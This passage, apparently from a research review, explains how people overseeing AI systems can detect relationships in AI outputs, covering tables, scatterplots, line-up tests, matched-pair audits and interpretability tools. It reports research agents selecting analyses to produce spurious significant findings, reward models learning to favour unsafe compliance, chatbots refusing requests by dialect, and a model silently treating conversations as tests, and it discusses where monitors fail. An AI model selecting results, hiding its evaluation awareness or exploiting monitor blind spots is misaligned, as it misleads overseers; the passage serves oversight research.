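| Simulated trials, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% by design |
| Real trials, no effect | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% by design |
| Simulated trials, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated trials, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The correction removes nearly all the excess false positives, but it also misses real effects that a planned test would have found. Some of these misses come from the agent's choice of analysis. In 12 of the 99 trials with the smaller effect, the agent picked an outcome that the programme had not changed.

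The method works only if the agent makes the same choice reasonably often. In the simulated trials without an effect, the agents repeated their original choice in only 10% of the samples where it looked favourable and 0.3% of the others. For 19 of the 99 findings, none of the 640 replays matched, so the method gave no estimate and treated the finding as non-significant. The agent must also describe its analysis truthfully and recognise when two descriptions mean the same thing, although a stronger model can check the matches. Its tendency to select must be about the same in the smaller samples as in the full data. The sampled units, such as people or countries, must also be independent, which rules out most time series and maps.

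Even when these conditions hold, the correction accounts only for the agent's own selection. A confound in the analysis still affects the corrected p-value. The prompt must also be independent of the data, so the method wouldn't cover the Meta employee who asked for a significant week. Someone who writes a new prompt after seeing the results has done part of the selecting, and rerunning the agent can't reproduce that part.

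## Displays for testing a relationship the overseer suspects

Selective replay takes hundreds of reruns to correct a single finding. An overseer who already suspects a particular relationship, such as one between flattery and good ratings, can start with a display of the relevant cases, which takes much less work. Researchers have tested several kinds of display, mostly using imaginary patients and abstract charts. Their results show how people read numbers and pictures in general, but people auditing AI may not read them the same way.

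### A table instead of single cases

In a 1965 paper separate from their score-light experiments, Ward and Jenkins tested whether a table improves people's judgments of a relationship. Participants learned whether clouds had been seeded and whether it had rained, then judged how much control the seeding had over the rain. One group saw the cases one at a time, another saw only a two-by-two table of the totals, and a third saw the cases first and then the table. According to Beyth-Marom, the table alone improved judgments substantially, and people who used it typically compared the two rates. Those who saw the cases first did not get the same benefit and relied on cells a and d, as did people who never saw a table.

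The third group could see all the counts when they answered, so forgetting can't explain their errors. They may have formed an opinion while watching the cases and stuck to it. The instructions may also have misled them by defining complete control as rain after every seeding and no rain otherwise, which describes cells a and d. But that definition evidently did less harm to people who saw only the table. If the result carries over to transcripts, an overseer should look at the table before she reads them.

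Without a table, people also make memory errors. Barnes (2005), in *The effect of memory for serially presented causal information*, showed people cases one at a time and later asked them to recall how many of each type they had seen. In two experiments, their judgments followed the remembered counts more closely than the real ones. A table removes these errors, but not mistakes in sorting the cases, like those Blanco and colleagues found with ambiguous tissue samples.

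Later results for plain tables are less encouraging. In the headache experiment by Barreiro and colleagues, 256 people saw data on the same 32 patients in one of four formats and rated the useless substance from 0 to 100.

| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One patient at a time | 59 |
| Table of numbers | 54 |
| Table of happy and sad faces | 45 |
| Frequency tree | 40 |

The table of numbers was not significantly better than single cases. The frequency tree starts with all 32 patients, divides them into the 24 who took the substance and the 8 who didn't, then divides each group by recovery. Counts like these, which include the size of each group, are called natural frequencies. They show that 18 of 24 patients recovered with the substance and 6 of 8 without it.

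In a second experiment with 390 people, adding the two group totals to an ordinary table, or colouring its rows, made no difference. The researchers also asked participants how they reached their answers.

| What people said they had considered | Share of people | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Only patients who took the substance | 34% | 72 |
| Both groups, but not their recovery rates | 21% | 66 |
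| Both recovery rates | 45% | 24 |

In a third experiment, the tree again produced lower ratings than the table of numbers (36 against 50), and more of the people who saw it compared the two rates. Among people who reasoned the same way, the format made no significant difference. The tree therefore probably helps by leading more people to the right comparison.

An overseer's dashboard could print both rates, which none of these formats did, so that she wouldn't have to do the division. But some participants had worked out that the rates were equal and still rated the substance highly. A few seem to have thought they were being asked how many patients recovered after taking it. The question on a dashboard for the flattery example should therefore be how much *more often* users rate an answer helpful when it flatters them than when it doesn't. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides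 (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* cites earlier research which found that a common outcome can also inflate judgments when people have the complete table.

Pictures of counts can mislead in another way. Cooper and Vallée-Tourangeau (2020), in *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency*, describe research in which people judged the same risk to be more serious when the picture contained 1,000 icons instead of 100. In their own experiment, however, people tended to judge relationships more accurately from a bar graph than from a table of numbers.

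### How strong a correlation looks

Some suspicions concern two quantities, such as an answer's length and the reward it gets. The usual display is a scatterplot, with one point for each answer. Rensink and Baldridge (2010), in *The Perception of Correlation in Scatterplots*, measured how strong a correlation looks without asking for a number. They showed 20 people one plot with a correlation of 0 and another with a correlation of 1, and had them adjust a third until it looked halfway between. People settled on a correlation of about 0.74. By repeating this with narrower ranges, the researchers arrived at a formula for the apparent correlation:

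g(r) = ln(1 − 0.875r) / ln(1 − 0.875)

Here r is the true correlation and g(r) is how strong it looks, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the two original plots. A correlation of 0.3 looks like about 0.15, and one of 0.5 looks like about 0.28. In *Drawn correlations consistent with underestimation of perceived correlations from scatterplots*, Cui, Kini and Liu (2024) give a similar figure, a guess of 0.25 for a true correlation of 0.5.

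People are also bad at comparing weak correlations. Rensink and Baldridge's participants needed a difference of about 0.19 to tell which of two plots showed the stronger correlation 75% of the time when the correlations were around 0.3, but only about 0.07 when they were around 0.8. An overseer comparing two reward models by eye, with length correlations of 0.3 and 0.4, would often misjudge which correlation was stronger.

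Chart design also affects how people judge correlations. Cleveland, Diaconis and McGill reported in 1982 that variables look more strongly correlated when the axes cover a wider range, which shrinks the cloud of points within the frame. *Ranking Visualizations of Correlation Using Weber's Law* (Harrison, Yang and colleagues, 2014) tested nine kinds of chart on 1,687 people. With every kind, people compared strong correlations more precisely than weak ones. For most kinds, precision also depended on whether the correlation was positive or negative, so a chart that clearly shows longer answers getting higher rewards may be poor at showing longer answers getting lower rewards.

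People may be responding to the overall look of a chart. In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), a simple classifier that received only summary statistics of the image nearly matched people's average thresholds, though it was not trained on human judgments. Designers might be able to use such a classifier to screen charts before testing them on people. In *Adjusting Point Size to Facilitate More Accurate Correlation Perception in Scatterplots* (2023), Strain, Stewart and colleagues made 150 people's estimates of correlation more accurate by shrinking the points far from the line of best fit.

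When an overseer has the data, software can print the correlation beside the plot, so the overseer doesn't need to estimate it by eye. The plot is still useful for finding what the coefficient doesn't show, such as a curve or a few extreme points that produce the whole correlation.

### When the labels change the reading

Prior beliefs can influence how people treat outliers. Xiong, Stokes and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See?*, imagine an analyst who expects environmental regulation to improve air quality but sees only a weak correlation. She notices a few outliers, and if she ignores them, the correlation looks as strong as she expected.

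In experiments on how belief affects correlation estimates, people saw four scatterplots with true correlations of 0.4 or 0.6. The axes were first labelled X and Y, then relabelled with real variables such as gun ownership and violent crime. People who believed two variables were strongly related overestimated the correlation by about 0.1, and those who believed they were unrelated underestimated it by about 0.1. A control group saw the plots twice with different letters, which ruled out repetition as the cause. The experiments can't show whether belief changed what people saw or only what they reported.

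An overseer who suspects that flattery raises ratings could have a colleague remove the labels from the plot, then record her estimate of the correlation before finding out which variables it shows. This wouldn't stop her from underestimating the correlation, but it would keep her expectations from influencing her estimate. Tables of numbers may also help, since Barreiro and colleagues cite another experiment by Xiong's group in which people showed less confirmation bias with tables than with bar charts.

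### Browsing charts and the line-up test

An overseer's suspicion can come from looking at charts, and an overseer who looks at enough of them will find a pattern in noise. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (2018), Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had people explore artificial datasets whose real relationships were known to the researchers. More than 60% of the findings people reported were false. Checking the findings against new data helped, and so did a statistical correction that counted every comparison a person had made, including those that led to no finding.

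The line-up test, which the statisticians Andreas Buja, Dianne Cook and colleagues proposed in 2009, helps people judge whether a pattern in a chart could be due to chance. Suppose the chart is a scatterplot of the lengths of an AI's answers against their rewards. A program hides it among 19 decoys, each made by shuffling the rewards among the answers. Shuffling breaks any relationship between length and reward but keeps the same values of each. A person who hasn't seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different. If length and reward are unrelated, the real plot is just like another shuffle, so she has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it.

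The same idea works for a table, where it can correct the false impression of a relationship that a large cell a gives. In the example of 200 chatbot answers, 120 were flattering and users rated 150 helpful. If a program shuffles the ratings, the number of flattering answers rated helpful will fall between 84 and 96 about 97% of the time. The real count of 90 is in the middle of that range, so nobody could pick out the real table. A count of 102, as in the version where flattery went with better ratings, would stand out.

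The 1 in 20 chance is simple arithmetic, so it applies to AI outputs too. But spotting a real relationship depends on the viewer's perception. With 100 points, a correlation of 0.3 or stronger would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time, but a correlation of 0.3 looks like 0.15, and the viewer could easily miss it among the decoys. The test also offers little protection if someone has already browsed a hundred charts and chosen the most striking one to hide. In that case, the test should use new data.

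### Error rates by group

A table of error rates by group is the display suited to checking whether an AI system treats some people worse than others. It is meant to keep overseers from trusting an overall average. There is some direct reason to expect it to help, because participants in the facial-expression experiments began to report bias when they saw the system do worse for one race. But they saw the system's performance on faces, and a table of percentages may not have the same effect.

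Such a table needs to separate the kinds of error. Suppose half of the messages from each of two groups are harmful, and a filter is meant to block those.

| | Harmless messages blocked | Harmful messages missed | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Group B | 2% | 10% | 6% |

The filter blocks group A's harmless messages five times as often as group B's, and it lets through five times as many harmful messages from group B as from group A. Yet the last column suggests that it treats the groups equally.

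Small groups cause false alarms. If a model's true error rate is 10% in every group, and an auditor checks 20 outputs for each of ten groups, there is a 76% chance that at least one group will show an error rate of 20% or more. Sorting the table by error rate puts that group at the top. Showing each rate's count and margin of error makes the problem visible, though the auditor still has to take these numbers into account.

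The table also can't show why the rates differ. As with the easy and hard requests, differences in what the groups ask for can create or reverse a gap. Adding a column for difficulty controls for only that confound.

### Matched pairs

With an AI system, an overseer can often avoid the problem by running an experiment. The overseer gives the system a matched pair of inputs, which differ in only one feature, and compares the outputs.

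Suppose a chatbot refuses 24 of 100 requests in an uncommon dialect and 12 of 100 in standard English. It may be reacting to the dialect, or the dialect speakers may ask more often about a subject it tends to refuse, such as medicines. To find out which, an auditor rewrites the 100 dialect requests in standard English without changing their content and sends them again. The table shows how many requests in each set of 100 the chatbot would refuse under the two explanations.

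| | Dialect requests | Same requests in standard English | Other users' requests in standard English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot reacts to dialect | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Chatbot reacts to subject | 24 | 24 | 12 |

A table of observed cases has only the first and last columns, which are the same under both explanations. Collecting more cases would measure the gap more precisely but would not show its cause. The overseer can tell the explanations apart only from the middle column, and filling it in requires sending the rewritten requests.

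If the number of refusals falls to 12, the auditor can check for chance by looking at the pairs.

| | Standard version refused | Standard version answered |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect version refused | 10 | 14 |
| Dialect version answered | 2 | 74 |

Only the 16 pairs with different outcomes provide evidence about whether dialect matters. If dialect had no effect, each of those pairs would be equally likely to differ in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur about 0.4% of the time. Someone used to ordinary contingency tables might look at the 10 pairs where both prompts were refused or the 74 where both were answered, so the display should probably show only the pairs with different outcomes. This is a prediction from research on tables that a user study would have to test.

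Adebayo and colleagues made pairs of this kind by pasting a hospital tag onto X-rays, but they compared the results by calculation and did not test whether people could interpret the pairs.

The two requests in a pair should differ only in the feature being tested. Rewriting a request can also change its length or politeness, and swapping a name to signal a user's race may signal age or social class as well. Chatbots can give different answers to the same request, so the auditor should send each version several times before attributing a difference to the wording. She also needs many pairs, since one striking example may be an exception. The result may not extend to other kinds of requests. For example, a chatbot's answers could change with the user's dialect in questions about medicines but not in questions about cooking.

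### Training people to compare the rates

An overseer who has only transcripts can't rely on a well-designed display. An alternative is to teach people to look for the missing comparison themselves. Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013), in *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, tried this in an 80-minute workshop with 60 adolescents.

At the start of the workshop, the researchers attached a small piece of ferrite to each student's wrist, claimed that it improved mental and physical abilities, and had the students solve puzzles while wearing it. They then explained that a high success rate among people who use a product doesn't show that it works unless it is compared with the rate among people who don't use it, and that the two groups should be alike in other ways. Finally, they told the students that the ferrite did nothing.

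Half the students took a computer test before the workshop and half took it afterwards. For each of 40 imaginary patients, they chose whether to give a medicine and saw whether the patient recovered. They did this for two medicines and rated each from 0 to 100.

| | Recovery with medicine | Recovery without medicine | Rating before workshop | Rating after workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless medicine | 75% | 75% | 62 | 31 |
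| Effective medicine | 75% | 12.5% | 70 | 72 |

The workshop halved the students' average rating of the useless medicine without lowering their rating of the effective one, so it did not just make them suspicious of everything. Trained students also gave the useless medicine to fewer of their patients (56%, against 75% for untrained students), and having more untreated patients for comparison accounted for part of the improvement. An auditor who learned the same habit would read more of the plain answers along with the flattering ones, which matters because a table cannot include plain answers that nobody has collected.

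The students took the test right after the lesson, and the test was very similar to the lesson. *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs* gives this as a reason to doubt that the learning would transfer to other situations. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* reports that later versions of the lesson for undergraduates also reduced causal illusions, including in tasks where participants only watched the cases. These tests used the same general kind of judgment task rather than AI outputs. The 2013 test also had no confound, so it can't show whether students who had learned to compare two rates would notice when the two groups were too different to compare.

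## Tools that search for relationships nobody has named

A display can only count features that someone has thought to record. If nobody marks which answers flatter the user, no table will show that flattering answers are preferred. Explanation methods for images have a similar limit, because they are most useful to someone who already suspects which cue the model is using.

Several research groups have therefore built tools that propose features. A program turns each output into numbers and looks for ways the outputs differ. A person or a language model then describes each difference in words. Ordinary statistics measure how strongly each feature is associated with an outcome, such as a rater's choice or a model's error, and the overseer still decides whether that relationship is wanted.

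### From pairs of answers to named features

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to seven public preference datasets. The tool represents the meaning of each answer as an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. For each comparison, it subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. The result captures how the two answers differ, but people can't interpret it.

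A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild this list of numbers from a few simpler parts, called features. It has 32 features, and on average four are active for any one pair. A feature is positive when the first answer has more of something, negative when the second does, and zero when it plays no part in the comparison.

At this stage the features have no names. To describe a feature, the tool picks five pairs of answers for which its value is very high and asks a language model what most clearly distinguishes the answers. It repeats this with different pairs until it has five candidate descriptions. For each candidate, another language model marks which answer in each of 300 new pairs fits the description better. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. The tool keeps the candidate with the highest fidelity, but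 drops the feature if that correlation could easily be due to chance.

The check is fairly lenient. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 passes after correcting for testing 32 features, although Movva and colleagues report high fidelity for most features. The check also uses only pairs where the feature is active. Suppose a feature responds to emojis in headings, and the language model calls it "uses emojis". The name will fit most of the pairs in the check. Pairs with emojis elsewhere, where the feature is zero, are left out, so the check doesn't reveal that the name is too broad.

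The last calculation is a logistic regression, which estimates how a rater's choice changes with the feature:

P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βz + γℓ))

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and the regression fits α, β and γ to the raters' choices. Including ℓ stops a preference for long answers from looking like a preference for headings, which long answers tend to have. Length is the only confound the regression controls for.

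### What the raters' choices went with

The table shows some of the features. Two of the collections are new here: PRISM, whose annotators often discussed controversial topics with chatbots, and a set of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
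| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

The tool puts the two answers in random order, so a change of −34 points means that, at equal length, the answer with more about sustainability won roughly 33% of the time and the other answer 67%. The annotators were probably rejecting answers that strayed from the question, rather than showing hostility to environmentalism. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, and 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

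The links in the table are all correlations, so they don't establish why a rater chose an answer. A reward model can learn them anyway. If it learns to give answers lower scores for discussing sustainability, it will do so even when a user asks how to cut a household's emissions. Similarly, raters who disliked uncertainty in HH-RLHF may just have wanted help, but a chatbot trained on their choices could learn never to express doubt.

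Movva and colleagues measured how well the features predict raters' choices, using AUC. Here, AUC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a comparison the first answer won than to one it lost, so guessing scores 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 and a reward model averaged 0.766. By the researchers' calculation, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over chance, so the named features don't capture about a third of the predictable part of raters' choices.

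They also had a language model compare the features with reasons that annotators had written for 5,000 of their choices. At least one active feature matched the annotator's reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. This second figure shows that the test is loose. If chance matches are equally common among the active features, about 41% of the reasons had a genuine match. People can also be wrong about their own reasons, so a feature that doesn't match may still be right.

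The refusal feature led to the most practical result. Its values were highest for comparisons in which one answer properly refused a harmful request and the other complied, and voters usually chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons with the strongest values and retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its other scores didn't change significantly. Guessing would score 25%, so the original model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The retrained model still got more than half the items wrong.

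This experiment establishes a cause, because the reward model changed when the researchers changed the labels, but it doesn't explain the voters' motives. It also depended on someone deciding that these refusals were right, because voters who sensibly rejected a chatbot for refusing harmless requests could have produced a similar statistic.

The tool can't find a preference for a trait if the paired answers never differ in that trait. If both answers always flatter the user, for example, the data contain no evidence about whether raters prefer flattery. Sycophancy is especially hard to find with this set-up because whether an answer endorses a user's false belief depends on what the user said and whether it was true. Movva and colleagues built the features from the answers without the prompts, and they removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. Adding the prompts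 didn't consistently improve predictions of raters' choices overall, but it might still matter for sycophancy.

### Different searches produce different lists

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) searches the same kind of data without an autoencoder. A language model reads one comparison at a time and proposes rules that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each rule to the comparisons and picks the answer the rule favors, or neither if the rule isn't relevant. Code counts how often these picks match the raters' choices, and the most successful rules form a "constitution" for the dataset.

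Findeis and colleagues looked for biases by testing 400 candidate rules on 1,000 comparisons, picking out suspicious ones by hand, and testing those on 13,253 comparisons. A rule to choose the "overly lengthy" answer matched 57% of the choices it applied to in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM. A rule to choose numbered lists matched 62% and 72%, though it applied to fewer comparisons.

The larger test matters because a search through 400 rules will find some that work by luck. A rule that is relevant to 100 comparisons but unrelated to the choices still has nearly a 3% chance of matching at least 60 of them, so about 11 of 400 such rules would do so. At least 12,000 of the comparisons in the larger test were new, which should eliminate most of the rules that worked by luck. With that much data, trivial relationships become the bigger problem, because a rule relevant to 10,000 comparisons needs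 to match only about 51% of the choices to be statistically significant.

One advantage of these tools over the AI agents that searched for publishable findings is that the number of candidate relationships is fixed and recorded, so a reviewer can correct for it.

Movva and colleagues compared the two tools on five datasets, taking each tool's top ten features from each dataset. With length held constant, 43 of the 50 features from their own tool significantly predicted raters' choices, compared with 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. When they put both sets into the same regressions, 34 and 21 remained significant, so each tool had found something the other missed. Inverse Constitutional AI did not report the preference for unsafe answers in Chatbot Arena, but it did better in the joint test on a dataset about safety. Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may explain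 the same choices equally well, so an overseer who gets a convincing list from one tool has found one possible explanation of the data.

### Descriptions that fit the examples but not the model

Movva and colleagues showed 47 features to three outside researchers, who rated all of them as interpretable. But a clear description can still be wrong. The best evidence of this comes from tools that look for groups of cases on which a model fails.

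Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested two such tools on a model that detects objects in photographs. The tools group similar photographs on which the model often fails. Fifteen people looked at 40 of these groups and described where they thought the model did badly, for example on stop signs in snow. For comparison, people also described random samples of the model's mistakes. For each of 180 descriptions, the researchers then found up to 40 other photographs that matched it and measured the model's accuracy on them, a step that earlier studies had mostly left out.

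People were more likely to be right when they used the tools than when they looked at random mistakes. But different people often described the same group differently, and the number of photographs that fitted a description did not predict whether it was correct. Earlier researchers had often assumed that a group in which most photographs share an obvious theme must reveal a real weakness.

An example shows why that assumption fails. Suppose a model misses 30% of stop signs in any weather, and 80% of the photographs have cloudy skies. Among 20 missed signs, about 16 will have cloudy skies. "Stop signs under clouds" describes the group well, but the model is no worse at detecting signs under clouds than in other weather. Because the group contains mostly failures, a person also needs to see the cloudy photographs on which the model succeeded. A person who names a weakness from such a group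 is relying on cell a, even though sophisticated software chose the examples.

An overseer can avoid this mistake by treating each description as a hypothesis and testing it on new cases, using matched pairs or a table of error rates.

### Language models as counters and checkers

Language models can also report relationships that aren't there, which is a reason not to let one do the whole job. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on a version of the imaginary-patient task. Each of 1,000 scenarios listed between 20 and 100 patients, who recovered equally often with and without a treatment. The models rated the treatment from 0 to 100, where 50 meant "quite effective". The correct answer was 0, though uncertainty about so few patients might justify a few points more.

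| Model | Median rating | Share of ratings that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 50 | 4.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 45 | 20.5% |

The models could see every case at once, so they didn't have the memory problems of people who see patients one at a time. Carro and colleagues did not test people on the same scenarios, and they point out that the models may simply avoid the ends of a rating scale. They also didn't ask the models to reason step by step. None of the scenarios included an effective treatment, so the results can't show whether the models would rate one higher. Newer models that run code can calculate the two recovery rates directly.

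Language models can also describe a correlation as causal. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) had the same three models write headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about coincidental correlations. Between 17.5% and 35.4% of the headlines stated or suggested a causal effect, compared with 22% in an earlier study of press releases written by people. A summary of preference data could go wrong in the same way, by reporting that raters "punish" sustainability.

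The tools for preference data are partly protected from these errors because the language model handles one or a few comparisons at a time and code does the counting. An overseer loses that protection by pasting a hundred comparisons into a chatbot and asking what the raters liked.

Movva and colleagues used one GPT-5 family model to check another's descriptions. If both models make the same mistake, they will agree and the check will miss it. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open models of various sizes to measure how often this happens when two models judge the same claims. On three datasets (inferences from short texts, yes-or-no questions and film reviews), typically 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. On simple facts, the figure was below 3%.

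The rate at which both models accept a false claim depends on how often each one errs and on how closely their errors are correlated:

rate of shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose two models each accept 25% of false claims. If their errors were independent, about 6% of false claims would get past both models. With a correlation of 0.36, 13% would.

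Choosing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. In the example, that would reduce shared errors only from 13% to 11%. Using two models that each accept 10% of false descriptions would reduce shared errors to about 4%, even with a correlation of 0.36. When the models came from different families, measured shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims with one way of reading the verdicts, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

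Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that models share some errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If both models accept both, they share an error. An overseer could adapt this to feature descriptions by asking each model which of two answers is more formal and then, in a fresh conversation, which is less formal. The check misses consistent mistakes. If a feature tracks length, and both models mistake every long answer for a formal one, they never contradict themselves. On the three harder datasets, the check proved that at least 2% to 11% of the claims both models accepted were false, well below the true share.

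These experiments used claims with known answers, and the models answered without reasoning first. The experiments don't show how often two models would agree on a wrong description of a feature. Having a person read a sample of the comparisons, including some where the feature is absent, is still a useful check.

### Letting raters edit the inference

The rater may be best placed to correct a description. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) show people, right after they make a choice, what a model would infer from it.

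A language model first lists reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. The method then finds a direction in the embeddings for each dimension, and the preference model learns only along those directions. After each choice, the screen shows an inference for each of three dimensions, for example that the person loves emotional depth. People can keep or remove each inference in one version, and change its strength on a five-step scale in the other.

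Wojtowicz and colleagues ran one experiment with 450 people on moral dilemmas and another with 449 people on films. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers measured how well a model could predict a choice it had not been trained on. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions, compared with random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
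| Adding keep-or-remove edits | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Adding edits of strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Random directions are a weak baseline. Compared with the ten directions along which the options varied most, the named dimensions did better on dilemmas and about equally well on films. The edits helped most when the model had been given only a few choices, because later choices provided much of the same information.

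In the film experiment, people clearly preferred a summary of their tastes that included their keep-or-remove edits, even though those edits didn't make predictions more accurate. They may have liked the summary because they had helped to write it. A rater's approval is therefore weak evidence that a description of their preferences is correct.

The researchers also applied the method to chatbot answers, but without testing it on people. The 15 dimensions, which included conciseness, structure and clarity, covered only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% to 17% in the other domains. By the researchers' measure, the 6% was 14% of what the best 15 directions could cover. The list therefore leaves out most differences between chatbot answers, but it may still include what raters care about, because ten dimensions covering 15% of the variation in moral dilemmas predicted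 choices well.

An overseer may need to see exactly those differences. The dimensions come from reasons that are plausible according to a language model, which is a sensible way to keep a preference model from learning shortcuts, such as that a student chose a university because its name comes early in the alphabet. But an auditor who wants to know whether an existing reward model has learned such a shortcut needs a tool that can also report implausible reasons.

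Editing could still help with the 1,000 comparisons in which raters chose accurate answers and accidentally rewarded agreement. If "agrees with the user" were one of the dimensions, a rater who had picked an answer for its accuracy could remove the inference that they preferred agreement. A rater who liked agreement without realising it might also remove it. The model would then predict that rater's choices less well, but it might train a better chatbot.

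### Reading a model's internal activity as text

All the tools so far work from finished outputs, so they can't find anything that leaves no trace there. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this limitation as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on safety work with near-term uses. As models do more reasoning without writing it down, people may catch fewer problems by reading the text. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

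*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces one way to look inside a model, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two copies of that model. One turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone. The researchers train the copies together to make the rebuilt activity as close as possible to the original. The description can contain anything, so nobody has to name a feature beforehand.

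In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a conversation as a test without saying so. On a benchmark where AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing that model's training data.

The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. A description can contain a false detail as long as the second copy can rebuild the activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their audit findings with other methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve a related tool that lists words for the concepts active inside a model, partly by adding a filter that removes spurious words. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity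 into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Each description also covers only one moment in one conversation. To find a pattern, an overseer has to collect many descriptions and compare how often a concept appears when the behaviour occurs and when it doesn't.

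## Dividing the judgment into smaller tasks

Comparing hundreds of transcripts or descriptions is a lot of work for one person. One remedy is decomposition, dividing a hard judgment into smaller ones for different people, tools or steps. An audit team can divide the work by case, so that each reviewer judges a batch of transcripts, or by role, so that each person does one kind of task and software combines the results. The choice between these matters a great deal for questions about covariation.

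### Dividing by case and dividing by role

Suppose users rate 75% of a chatbot's flattering answers helpful and 55% of its plain ones. An audit team has 100 answers of each kind and 20 reviewers. Each reviewer reads five flattering and five plain answers, then reports whether flattery seems to go with better ratings. The standard error of the gap that a reviewer sees is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / n + 0.55 × 0.45 / n)

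where n is the number of answers of each kind. With five of each, it is about 30 percentage points, which is more than the true gap of 20. With 100 of each, it is about 7 points.

About 64% of such reviewers would see better ratings for flattering answers, 21% would see no difference, and 15% would see better ratings for plain ones. Only about 4% would see a statistically significant gap, and there is a 45% chance that none of the 20 would. If the team leader asks to hear only about clear problems, the reviewers may well report nothing. Yet in a single table of all 200 answers, chance alone would produce a gap of 20 points only about 0.3% of the time.

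If the reviewers sent back their counts, the team could add up the 20 small tables to get the full one and lose nothing. Asking each reviewer for a conclusion instead loses evidence. Even if the team tallied the conclusions, a reviewer who saw a gap of one answer would count as much as one who saw a gap of four.

Dividing the work by role avoids this. One person names the features to record, including possible confounds such as question difficulty, perhaps with suggestions from a search tool. Other people code each answer for those features without knowing the hypothesis. Software calculates ΔP and its margin of error, overall and within each level of difficulty. A person then decides whether the relationship is a problem.

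The coders shouldn't see the ratings, because knowing them could influence how they classify unclear cases, as happened with the ambiguous tissue samples in the study by Blanco and colleagues. Suppose 80 answers are clearly flattering, 80 are clearly plain and 40 could be either, and users rate 75% of each group helpful. In the worst case, a coder who expects flattery to raise ratings classifies the 30 unclear answers rated helpful as flattering and the other 10 as plain. The table then shows that users rated 90 of 110 flattering answers helpful (82%) and 60 of 90 plain ones (67%). The 15-point gap comes entirely from how the coder classified the unclear answers.

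Coders who don't know the ratings still make mistakes, but these mostly make a real gap look smaller. If they misclassify 10% of each kind in the first example, the expected gap falls from 20 points to 16. Having two people code the same sample helps the team estimate how often coders make mistakes.

### Formulas and expert judgment

The best support for having software combine the evidence comes from research on prediction outside AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as how well students would do, and found that the formulas did better. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, explains this by arguing that people, especially experts, are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it.

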